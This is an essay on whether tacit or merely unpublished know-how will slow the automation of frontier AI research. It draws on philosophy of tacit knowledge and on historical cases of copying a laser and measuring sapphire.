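# Tacit and merely unpublished knowledge in training frontier AI models

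## The argument that unwritten know-how will slow the automation of AI research

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them. Training them takes a great deal of know-how, which here means whatever a person or team must know or be able to do to carry out a task well, whether or not anyone has ever stated it. Much of this know-how appears in no public paper. Philosophers call knowledge tacit when its holder can use it but cannot fully put it into words, and several writers on AI suspect that much of the know-how for training models is tacit. If so, AI systems, which learn mostly from text, will have trouble taking over the research that produces their successors. But the know-how may instead be missing from public papers because labs have written it down and not published it.

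### How labs make a frontier model

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run is a single round of setting them from data. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then turns this predictor into a useful assistant, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scored well. According to *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, a lab does only a few big pretraining runs a year and has to fit its improvements into those, while post-training can improve almost continuously.

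A failed large run wastes a lot of money, so researchers try their ideas on small models first. For Tülu 3, a post-training project that Lambert's team at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, about 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and finished within a day. About 19% used a 70-billion-parameter model, and only a handful used the full 405 billion. The results of small trials don't always hold for larger models. In the interviews behind Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a researcher from a leading AI company said that training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers have to decide which small results to believe, and this is one of the decisions that people suspect depend on tacit knowledge.

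*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes the daily work of eight researchers and engineers, whom Owen interviewed for the research group Epoch AI. Four of them had helped to develop large models at frontier labs or in leading open-source projects. Between them, the eight planned research directions, wrote and debugged code, distributed runs across large clusters of chips, monitored those runs and interpreted the results. Six said that planning was extremely important, but it seemed to take little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took up much of the time. Monitoring a large run is a separate skill, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes as a matter of "heuristics and on-the-fly interventions".

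Labs used to publish more of this. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the model's size, its mix of training data and its main training settings. The company's March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld all of these, citing competition and safety. Anthropic and Google publish similarly little about their flagship models, and Interconnects calls even the way the labs organise their training teams "a closely guarded secret". But the Allen Institute still releases its training recipes, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek does too, to a fair extent.

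### What a lab writes down as it works

A lab that keeps secrets from outsiders can still keep records for itself. To run an experiment, a researcher edits code and fills in a configuration file, which lists the settings. The run produces a log. Software called an experiment tracker stores the settings, measurements and results of each experiment so that colleagues can compare hundreds of them. (The Tülu 3 team evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of models in four or five months.) The lab's internal records also include planning documents, incident reports and chat messages.

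Researchers keep records of their work, but they don't write them as textbooks. One of Owen's interviewees maintained "a big spreadsheet of all experiments that are planned", with a timetable. But by communication the interviewees mostly meant informal exchanges within a project, and they often described papers and documentation as an afterthought.

As AI agents do more of the research, more of it is recorded in text. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a search engine or a computing cluster. Labs already let agents work in the labs' own code, and the agents leave transcripts. Chan and colleagues note that such logs make an AI system's work easier to audit than the equivalent human work.

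### The argument in four steps

Put together from its various versions, the argument for a tacit barrier goes like this:

1. Large training runs depend on know-how that is absent from public sources.
2. Nobody has written that know-how down anywhere, inside the lab or outside it.
3. An AI system can acquire only what someone has written down.
4. So AI cannot take over the work until it learns as people do, on the job.

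Few people state the argument this neatly. One early version appeared in January 2025 on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had asked about AI systems that would raise the output of a lab's researchers as much as if they worked ten times faster. Newman replied that this would mean automating at least 90% of what they do, and that the last part of the 90% reaches into "the long tail of tasks that require taste, subtle tacit knowledge, etc." He acknowledged that he had 35 years of experience as a software engineer but none of AI labs. He drew an analogy to junior developers he had managed, who were competent but did not understand the situation well enough to make good choices, and he had not found it easy to pass that understanding on.

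Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, made a more technical version of the argument. Suppose trick A improves a small model but needs the model's internal state in one format, while the lab's big runs already use trick B, which is fast because it keeps that state in a different format. Somebody must drop one trick or find a clever way to reconcile them. With "a thousand little things" like this, adding a new idea to a frontier run takes a knowledge of the whole system that, in his view, only senior researchers have. That may well be true of people, but the clash between A and B is recorded in the lab's code. An agent might still fail to notice it, but that would be due to a lack of skill at reading code rather than a lack of written information.

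Greenblatt answered that a company could train a system specifically on its own code and infrastructure, so that the system would need only the context of the project at hand. He estimated that a week's work comes to fewer than 20,000 lines of code and commands, at roughly ten tokens (words or pieces of words) a line, with not much more than the same amount of input. This fits within a window of a million tokens, the amount of text that a model of the time could take in at once. He granted that models may not use such a window as well as people use their memories. His estimate is relevant only if the context an agent needs exists as text, and neither he nor Newman had evidence from inside a lab on whether it does.

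The best-known defence of the step about what an AI system can acquire is *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending the student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. No student would learn to play. He argues that users can teach a language model only in this way, because the model does not change as it works. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* applies the point to automated AI research. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would work out the algorithm for human-level AI.

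The saxophone is a good example of something that written notes cannot convey, but in Patel's example from technical work, one line in a file would have preserved the missing knowledge. Claude Code, a coding agent, would often undo an optimisation that it and Patel had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the optimisation. Patel expects text summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering, which he calls "very text-based", and a large part of AI research is software engineering.

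The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the fullest recent case for this argument in 2026, in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*. An agent that works for longer than its memory allows must pass notes to a fresh copy of itself. Lee argues that hunches and half-formed theories are lost in the handover, since by definition nobody can write them down, and he thinks original insights grow out of them. His workplace example gives this argument little support. As an intern at Google in 2010, he spent weeks reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database. But the knowledge he lacked was in Google's own systems and documents, and he concedes that a coding agent would not have needed weeks. His own career is a better example, because he could not pass on more than 20 years of reporting experience to another journalist as a set of notes.

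Lee also describes an experiment that counts against the claim that AI can acquire only what someone has written down. He pasted nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay into ChatGPT, which named him as the author but could not explain how it had identified him. No text states what makes Lee's prose recognisable, so the model must have picked this up from many examples of his writing. Lee's considered view is the narrower one that models form such implicit knowledge in training and hardly at all afterwards. That premise is more defensible, but labs have an obvious response, which is to train models on the internal records. Greenblatt had suggested something similar, continuous training on all of a company's internal use of its AI, though he expected confidentiality to rule out some of the data. He left open whether models would learn enough from so little data.

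### Unpublished is not the same as unwritten

Much of the evidence in this debate supports the claim that the know-how is absent from public sources, but people treat it as showing that nobody has written the know-how down. In the standard case, a competent team follows a lab's paper closely and ends up with a worse model because the paper left out something that mattered. The missing piece might have been the proportions of the training data, which are in a configuration file at the lab, or a change of settings halfway through the run, which is in a log. It might also have been an engineer's feel for when a run is going wrong, which may not be recorded anywhere. An outsider can't tell which of these it was. One of Owen's interviewees mentioned in passing that "some papers are not reproducible, and we need some sources of data". In that instance, part of what was missing was data, which is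 not tacit knowledge.

A second interviewee told Owen that a typical research paper would not describe much of their work, because it consisted of dealing with problems in large computing clusters. This is good evidence that papers omit such work. But cluster problems also leave behind error messages, tickets and code changes, and the remark doesn't show how much of the work someone could learn from those.

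Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers from rivals, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Some of the know-how surely exists only in those researchers' heads, but the bonuses are weak evidence of this. A company cannot lawfully take a rival's records, so it would have to hire people even if the rival had documented everything. An older example is weak evidence for the same reason. An answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are AGI labs building up important intangibles*, observed that Anthropic had set up the infrastructure for training large models in under a year "with the benefit of experience". Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and brought what they remembered, whether or not it had been written down.

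There is also some evidence that writing know-how down helps a great deal. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors. Interconnects estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply its approach now that the recipe is public, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating extensively documented work. These are one practitioner's estimates for post-training well below the scale of a frontier lab, and the engineers would bring skills of their own. Still, a tenfold difference would be odd if the important know-how could not be written down.

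None of this shows that a lab's records are complete. A company can store every log and message and still depend on a few people who know which ones to ignore. Another of Owen's interviewees thought that good research in a new area is possible partly because researchers write the code themselves and see every decision it involves. If that is right, reading a full record of those decisions might not give someone the same understanding.

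### Two readers

The force of the argument depends on who lacks the know-how. An outsider with only public sources, such as a start-up, a government programme or an AI model trained on the open internet, can be held back by know-how that is merely unpublished. The outsider can still hire people or rediscover things by experiment, but both take money and time. Secrecy does not hold back an AI system inside the lab that has permission to read the lab's records. The argument has force against such a system only if the know-how is missing from the records too and the system cannot work it out from them or from its own experiments.

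One of Owen's interviewees made nearly the same distinction in 2024. This person said a task can be well defined for an agent either because its training data included similar examples or because someone gives it the relevant documentation, as they would a human colleague. The training data is unlikely to contain similar examples for novel research, but the lab can choose to provide documentation. Owen writes that many details of organising a run across many machines "are not captured in training data", and that it is unclear whether this is a major obstacle. It may well be one for an outside model, but training data matters much less for an agent that can read the lab's documentation.

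### What the answer changes in forecasts

The leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced the statement in his newsletter. Chan and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark thought that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, starting with models below the frontier. He wrote that frontier models could take longer because they are expensive and depend on many people "working extremely hard". Patel's 2025 essay, by contrast, gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. A forecaster who accepts the four-step argument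 would have to expect something like Patel's date, but could expect automation sooner if the know-how is mostly in the records.

The size of the effect is a separate question from its timing. Greenblatt pointed out that AI need not cover the whole long tail, since researchers can move towards the lines of work where it helps most. Ruthenis thought the judgement of senior researchers would limit the productivity gain to about a factor of two. Experiments may also limit progress. The five researchers whom Forethought interviewed in March 2024 considered a lab with 900 times its normal supply of skilled labour, all of it AI. They guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time and computing power needed for experiments as the main constraint.

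The two explanations also differ in how much warning the rest of the world would get. Patel expects a broken early version of on-the-job learning to reach the public well before a good one, because labs have an incentive to release their advances quickly. If the obstacle is instead access to records, a lab can remove much of it by changing an agent's permissions, and people outside the lab might not notice.

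## What it means for knowledge to be tacit

In ordinary English, tacit means unspoken. Two firms with a tacit agreement could put it in writing if they wanted to. The stronger philosophical sense, in which the holder cannot put the knowledge into words, comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins finds a tension throughout the literature between knowledge that "is not" made explicit and knowledge that "cannot" be. The same tension is present in the debate about AI labs.

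### Telling and doing

Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His main example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by combining many small muscular movements. She knows how to make them but can't say what they are, and she may have a completely wrong theory of how she keeps her balance. The more famous wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

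Polanyi explained this by how attention works. We know some things by attending to them, and others by relying on them while we attend to something else. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. Polanyi thought that intellectual skills, which are closer to what AI researchers do, work in the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside. Most of us can recognise a face without being able to list the features we recognise it by. The British police of the time had 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins that witnesses could combine into a likeness, but even then the likeness was only one clue among others.

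Sometimes another person can identify what someone knows but can't tell. Polanyi describes an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock at the right syllables but couldn't correctly say which ones they were, although the experimenters had a list of them. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can likewise identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which makes the skill less tacit. He added that such studies are always incomplete, because someone who has mastered every fragment of a skill must still discover the knack of combining them.

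Polanyi also meant something very broad by "cannot tell". He argued that any instruction leaves out something that the pupil has to discover by intelligent effort. This is true even of defining a word by pointing at an object. He concluded that all knowledge ultimately relies on tacit knowing. If he was right, a public textbook on machine learning has the same gap, yet AI systems have evidently learned a good deal from textbooks. So a tacit component in this broad sense can't explain why a lab's know-how would be beyond an AI system's reach.

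The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made a related argument in a 1945 lecture, published as *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946). He distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argued that no amount of the first adds up to the second. A good chess player might tell a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. Even after memorising them all, the poor player may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and applies it stupidly.

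Ryle argued that the poor player needs more than a further truth about when and how to use the maxims. Using that truth would also take intelligence, so the player would need another truth about how to use it, and so on forever. If every intelligent act had to start with considering a rule intelligently, no intelligent act could ever start. At some point a person must simply be able to do the thing. The chess example is hard to dispute, but philosophers still disagree about exactly how to reconstruct Ryle's argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*.

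Ryle wrote that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he mentioned Izaak Walton on fishing and Mrs Beeton on cooking as people who had extracted the principles of a practice. But he thought that readers of such books still have to acquire the skill through exercises, helped by criticism, examples and some maxims. A lab's records could therefore contain everything about training models that anyone can state, and someone who had read them all might still train models badly. The remedy would be practice with correction, and an AI agent with access to a computing cluster can practise a great deal, at least on small models.

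Know-how in the usual business sense is broader than Ryle's knowing how because it also includes plain facts, such as a number in a configuration file.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, denied that Ryle had found a separate kind of knowledge. On their account, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. This is knowledge of a fact, like knowing where the station is. They answer Ryle's regress argument by pointing out that people can act on a fact without first rehearsing it. Someone leaving a room can act on the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door without thinking about the knob. They also require the rider to grasp the way of riding in a practical manner, since a spectator who points at a cyclist and correctly thinks "that is a way for me to ride" doesn't yet know how. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*,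 replied that they had given no reason to take their proposal seriously.

The dispute matters less to AI labs than one might expect. Even if knowing how is knowledge of a fact, an expert may be able to convey that fact only by demonstrating and saying "like this", which doesn't help someone who has only the written record. If Ryle is right instead, his argument doesn't rule out a machine acquiring a skill by practice. Either way, someone has to find out what a particular learner needs besides text.

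### Three obstacles to putting knowledge into words

Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. The definition deliberately covers both cases. His 2010 book separates them by distinguishing three kinds of tacit knowledge, according to what stops people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge stays unstated because of how people happen to deal with one another. Somatic tacit knowledge stays unstated because of the limits of the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and a person acquires it by living or working among the members.

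The relational kind is the most important one for AI labs, and Collins divides it further. Some of it is knowledge that people conceal. In a study Collins quotes, traditional Japanese potters expected apprentices to "steal" the master's secrets by watching him work. Whatever an AI lab keeps from its competitors is concealed knowledge in this sense, though the lab presumably doesn't hide most of it from its own staff. Other knowledge is ostensive, which means people convey it by pointing, because a full description would be too long to say or follow. And some is too much trouble to write down. Collins gives the example of an old warehouseman who can walk straight to any part but couldn't list where everything is. The company could replace his knowledge with numbered racks and a catalogue, but while he is reliable it may be cheaper to keep asking him.

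Collins's next sub-kind, mismatched saliences, can occur even when A is willing to make the effort to tell B everything. A can't list everything, so A has to guess what B already knows. A guesses wrong and leaves out a trivial but essential detail, and B doesn't ask about it because B doesn't know anything is missing. Collins thinks this is a stronger case than secrecy, because A's willingness to share doesn't fix it. An agent that can search a lab's records is somewhat better placed than B, since it can look for what it lacks without relying on A's guess, but it still has to notice that something is missing.

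The last kind is unrecognised knowledge, where A does something the right way out of luck or habit and neither A nor B knows that it matters. B can pick up the habit by working next to A, but no one can put it in the instructions until somebody discovers that it does.

Collins argues that people could write down any one piece of relational tacit knowledge, but never all of it at once. Some people will always keep secrets, full catalogues take too much work, nobody can know what everyone else is thinking, and science will always have effects that it hasn't yet explained. None of these obstacles comes from the nature of knowledge, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins describes the relational kind as "tacit for no deep reason".

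Collins counts secrets as tacit knowledge. He admits that the category is a ragbag, but defends it because people learn secrets the way they learn other tacit knowledge, by spending time with those who have it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, sees these cases as a sign that the relationship between tacit and explicit knowledge is ambiguous. Calling secrets tacit confuses the argument about AI labs, because it groups a number that a lab withholds with a skill like a cyclist's balance.

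Some of the obstacles also depend on cost, which changes over time. No lab would pay an engineer to write down every small adjustment and the reason for it, but an agent's transcript includes most of the adjustments, and some of the reasons, at almost no extra cost.

Somatic tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle for machines than its fame suggests. Polanyi published a rule for balancing on a bicycle: the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed and inversely proportional to the angle of imbalance. Nobody can apply this rule while riding on Earth because human nerves are too slow. But Collins points out that on a small asteroid with hardly any gravity, a rider would topple slowly enough to look up the correction in a booklet. Collins concludes that the limits of the human body have little or no bearing on what machines can do.

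Chess is a harder case. Grandmasters win largely by seeing patterns that they can't fully explain, but the program Deep Blue beat them in the 1990s by calculating further ahead. In 2010 no machine played the way humans do, though Collins saw no reason in principle why one never would. Programs that learned from millions of games against themselves have since come closer. Editing a configuration file doesn't require quick reflexes, but an experienced engineer looking at the charts of a training run may, like a grandmaster, see patterns that they can't fully explain.

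Collins considers collective tacit knowledge the heart of the subject. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic tacit knowledge, but riding one in traffic also takes collective knowledge of how drivers and cyclists treat each other, which differs between Amsterdam and Delhi and changes over the years. In his office example, a machine can copy a clean page, but a typist with a messy original has to judge how many mistakes to correct, which depends on who wants the document and why. AI labs presumably have similar conventions, such as how strong a result has to be before it is worth a colleague's time.

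In 2010 Collins thought that no machine could make such judgements and that no one could foresee how to build one that would. One of his examples was a passage of garbled English, which readers repair without effort, knowing what to fix and when to give up. The example no longer holds, because any current language model can repair such a passage. Models learned to do so from an enormous amount of human writing, which may be a way of joining a society, though not one Collins anticipated. He had hedged by saying that collective knowledge is beyond explanation only "as far as we can foresee". His requirement that a learner stay in touch with a changing group still counts somewhat against a model whose training ended months ago. Patel makes a similar complaint about AI systems that don't learn on the job. A lab's chat messages would give such a model part of what it has missed.

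Collins warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner. So when researchers report that they couldn't get a method to work until they had spent a week with its inventors, what they were missing could have been a knack or a single number, and we can't tell which from their experience.

### The displaced codebook

An observer can also mistake written knowledge for unwritten knowledge. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) thought that their fellow economists had come to call any knowledge tacit if they couldn't see it written down. Their analysis, which Kimble sets out in detail in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, centres on what they call a codebook, an authoritative dictionary or set of standards that people use to interpret the documents of their field.

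A group that works smoothly with no codebook in sight may not have one, or its members may know it so well that they hardly ever open it. Cowan, David and Foray call the second case a displaced codebook. Their example is a group of scientists in a highly codified field who have absorbed the rules so thoroughly that nobody mentions them until a dispute breaks out or somebody's memory fails. They argued that many of the studies said to demonstrate the crucial role of tacit knowledge were really of groups like this, and relied on "an overly casual observational test".

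Knowledge can look tacit even when it is written down. An engineer at an AI lab might set up a large training run in an hour, from memory, when every step is in an onboarding guide they read two years ago. To a visitor, this could look like pure craft. Checking what newcomers read, or what people consult when two engineers disagree, would be a better test of whether the knowledge is written down than watching the engineer. Even if a guide exists, it may be incomplete or out of date.

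Even where no codebook exists, Cowan, David and Foray don't assume that the knowledge is hard to put into words. If everyone agrees about what to do, nobody has a reason to write it down. Few households, for example, have a written rule about who takes out the bins. For an economist, they say, the decision to codify depends on costs and benefits. They set aside knowledge that people cannot articulate at all as "not very interesting", but it matters for AI labs because the argument for a tacit barrier depends on it.

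Critics replied that a codebook is never enough on its own. As Kimble reports, Paul Duguid objected that readers need some means of understanding the codebook itself. Either it explains itself, which is circular, or they need a second codebook to explain the first, then a third to explain the second. This is Ryle's regress again, applied to manuals. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall similarly argued in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (2002) that any discussion of codification has to separate knowledge about the world from skills. They also denied that writing knowledge down is always progress. For example, according to Kimble, early efforts to manage knowledge at the office-equipment company Xerox captured how the company thought people should work and ignored what they had learned in practice, which later turned out to be vital.

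The critics are right that using any manual takes skill that the manual does not contain, but this doesn't mean the skill is rare or exists only inside one organisation. The regress ends with a reader who already has enough skill to follow the manual. An engineer who has trained large models at one lab would have nearly all the skill needed to use a rival lab's manuals. Experiments would have to show how much of that skill an AI system has. Cowan, David and Foray concede that what is codified for one person may be tacit for another and incomprehensible to a third.

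### Sorting a lab's know-how

These arguments suggest a way to sort a lab's know-how, according to what a newcomer would have to do to get it. Choose one item and one reader, ask the following questions in order, and stop at the first "yes":

1. Does a public source state it? If so, it is published know-how.
2. Does one of the lab's internal records state it? If so, it is recorded know-how.
3. Can the reader infer it from traces such as code history, configuration files, logs and results? If so, it is recoverable know-how.
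4. Would staff state it if someone asked them? If so, it is unrecorded but sayable know-how.

An item with four "no" answers counts as strictly tacit know-how. No written account conveys it, so people have to learn it through practice or by working with others who have it.

The questions are ordered by how much help the reader needs. Anyone can read a public source. Recorded know-how requires permission, and recoverable know-how requires permission and some investigation. For sayable know-how, the reader also needs access to people who remember it. Most of what Collins calls relational knowledge gets a "yes" to at least one of these questions.

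"Stating" knowledge has to mean stating it well enough for a particular reader to act on it. For example, a note might read, "If the loss spikes early, lengthen the warm-up." The loss measures the model's prediction errors, and the warm-up is the start of a run, when the training software raises the size of its adjustments from near zero. The note is a complete instruction for someone who has trained a few models, but a novice doesn't know how big a jump counts as a spike or how much longer the warm-up should be. Similarly, one of the laser builders Collins studied knew that certain wires had to be "short" and still made them too long. The note is recorded know-how only for the expert. What the novice is missing may be in a textbook or old logs, or it may be something only a colleague knows.

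An AI system may have been trained on every public paper about training and still have no information about a particular lab, so it can have an expert's knowledge of one item and a novice's knowledge of the next. Classifications of what is tacit for an AI system also go out of date. A more capable model can infer more from the same logs, so an item can move from strictly tacit to recoverable even if the lab documents nothing new.

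The procedure also has to be applied to small items. "How to train a frontier model" would get four noes, even though it covers thousands of things, many of which are recorded in files. Polanyi pointed out that splitting it up can leave the skill of combining the pieces off the list, so that skill needs its own entry.

### Six items from model training

Suppose the reader has trained medium-sized models elsewhere, has never worked at this lab and can now open all its internal records. The reader could be a person or an AI agent with similar abilities. The six examples below are invented but ordinary, and they show which knowledge would be tacit for this reader.

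| Item | Placement | Contestable? |
|---|---|---|
| The highest learning rate used in the last big run | Recorded | No |
| The reason the team chose that rate | Recoverable | Yes, the traces may suggest the wrong reason |
| A failed experiment that nobody wrote up | Recoverable | Partly, since the cause of the failure may be unclear |
| An agreement, made in a meeting without minutes, to leave one test set alone until the final check | Unrecorded but sayable | No |
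| An inherited step in the data processing that prevents a problem nobody knows about | Strictly tacit, by default | Yes, one sentence would convey it |
| A sense that a result looks wrong | Strictly tacit | Yes, experts can state parts of it |

The learning rate, a number that controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, is recorded in the run's configuration file. Such settings became recorded rather than published know-how when OpenAI stopped publishing them, but they were still as easy to put into words.

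The reason for choosing a learning rate can be harder to find than the rate itself. A planning document may record it. Suppose none does, but the experiment tracker shows six small trials at different rates, and the team's choice did best. A reader can infer a good reason for the choice, but it may not be the team's. The team may have copied the rate from its previous model, or been cautious because a higher rate had once ruined a large run. The inferred reason is enough for a reader who only wants a sensible rate for a similar run, but someone who wants to know whether a higher rate is safe needs the real one.

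When nobody writes up a failed experiment, the experiment tracker still has its settings and a curve that got worse until someone stopped the run. From these, a reader can tell that the team tried the idea and that it failed. It is harder to tell whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug, although a bug fix an hour later would strongly suggest a bug. If the researcher ran the experiment outside the tracker and deleted the files, they can still describe it, but only for as long as they remember it and stay at the lab.

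Anyone who was at the meeting could explain the agreement not to use the test set in one sentence. Nobody wrote it down because everyone concerned was there, which makes it a case of mismatched saliences. The traces it left would mislead a newcomer, who would see that nobody had touched the test set for months, conclude that the team had forgotten it, and start using it. Asking a colleague would prevent this, but the newcomer has no reason to ask.

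The inherited data step is an example of Collins's unrecognised knowledge. The code shows that the team performs the step, but no record or person connects it with the problem it prevents. If an old run left the step out and went badly, the reader might make the connection from the logs. Otherwise it would take a new experiment. The item therefore gets four noes, even though anybody could write the connection down once somebody had discovered it. So the last category includes things no one has noticed as well as things no one can say, and a count of its contents will overstate how much is strictly tacit. An agent that reuses the lab's code will benefit from the step without understanding it, as Collins's learner does by picking up a colleague's habit.

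The sense that a result looks wrong is the best candidate for strictly tacit know-how, the kind that no written account conveys. A researcher looks at a chart and doesn't believe it, much as Polanyi's doctor recognises a disease. When a colleague presses her, she may say that the curve is too smooth, or that the gain is too large for such a small change. Polanyi would expect these remarks to fall short of the whole skill, while a sceptical economist would ask whether anyone has ever had a good reason to write out the rest. Collins would probably divide the skill into an ability to see patterns and a feeling for what the field regards as too good to be true. Even if the skill is strictly tacit, that doesn't put it out of reach for AI, because a machine that learns from thousands of past results and how researchers judged them doesn't need a written account.

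## What happened when documents and people were separated

Cases where documents moved without people, or people without documents, help show where the know-how was. A team that succeeds quickly with the files alone, without meeting the people who wrote them, must have found most of what it needed there, while one that keeps failing until somebody visits was missing something. Nobody has tested this in a controlled experiment, but sociologists and historians have studied several cases that come close, mostly in experimental physics and nuclear weapons.

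### Copying a laser from papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when no one else had got past about half an atmosphere. It became known as the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique spread. He found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people there and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or it didn't.

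Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Usually this meant visits and phone calls, but four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved somebody moving for a longer period. People often went home after one visit, failed and phoned again. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser also failed.

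The papers were inadequate for several reasons, including deliberate omission. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to show that you have done the work but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some laboratories were similarly guarded with visitors, answering their questions but volunteering nothing.

Other omissions were unintentional. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins recalled a large capacitor that had to sit close to the laser's top electrode. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold it there. Those with only the circuit diagram, which doesn't show how far apart the parts are, naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the connecting lead was then too long for the laser to work.

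Sometimes the experts were wrong about what mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossibly difficult. But another laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Collins estimated that conversation between the laboratories would have saved about six months and £2,000.

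Collins concluded that skills do not pass "through the medium of the written word". His evidence supports only the narrower claim that the writing available in 1971 wasn't enough. The capacitor's position and the adequacy of banister rail could each be stated in one sentence. The visitors had learned which details to write down, and the earlier writers either hadn't known them or hadn't wanted to share them. As far as Collins reports, none of the British teams could search the Canadians' notebooks for failed attempts, which is roughly what an AI agent inside a lab could do. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build from a later article that included scale drawings and part numbers, and it had started by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

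There was also a limit to what any copyist could have learned. One of Collins's informants said that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five. One of the laser's developers had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

### Measuring sapphire

In the sapphire case, other groups could not reproduce a Moscow group's measurements from documents, and the early visits did not solve the problem either. The quality factor, or Q, of a material indicates how long it rings after being struck. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

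The measurement is simple to describe. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and measures how fast the vibration dies away. But the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air all drain energy from the crystal, which makes the reading too low.

In 1998 members of the Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the team tried 20 ways of hanging it without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after a week's work they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later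 repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Most of what the team learned from Checkhov is easy to state. He pumped air out of the chamber for half as long as they did, because most runs did not need the best vacuum. He used a very short thread, and he preferred fine Chinese silk to their steel piano wire. He greased the silk, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The team also said they had learned patience. They had tended to accept a value that came up several times in one morning, while Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed one.

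Some of this was already in print. The Russians' own book on the subject recommended a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal, and suggested pork fat. It also had a diagram with a very short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily have taken the drawing for a schematic. So the documents contained relevant know-how, but readers couldn't tell which details to take literally. Knowing how much grease to use is a better candidate for strictly tacit know-how. A Glasgow physicist judged the amount from the faint band the grease left on the crystal, and said he could "sort of tell" from having done it before.

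Writing might even convey some of the patience an experiment requires. Collins suggested that papers should report how hard a result was to get, such as that it took 17 months and about 165 runs the first time and takes about seven runs now. A reader who knew this would know not to give up after twenty runs. Physicists leave this information out because they would consider it a sign of weakness, but an AI lab's experiment tracker normally counts the attempts anyway.

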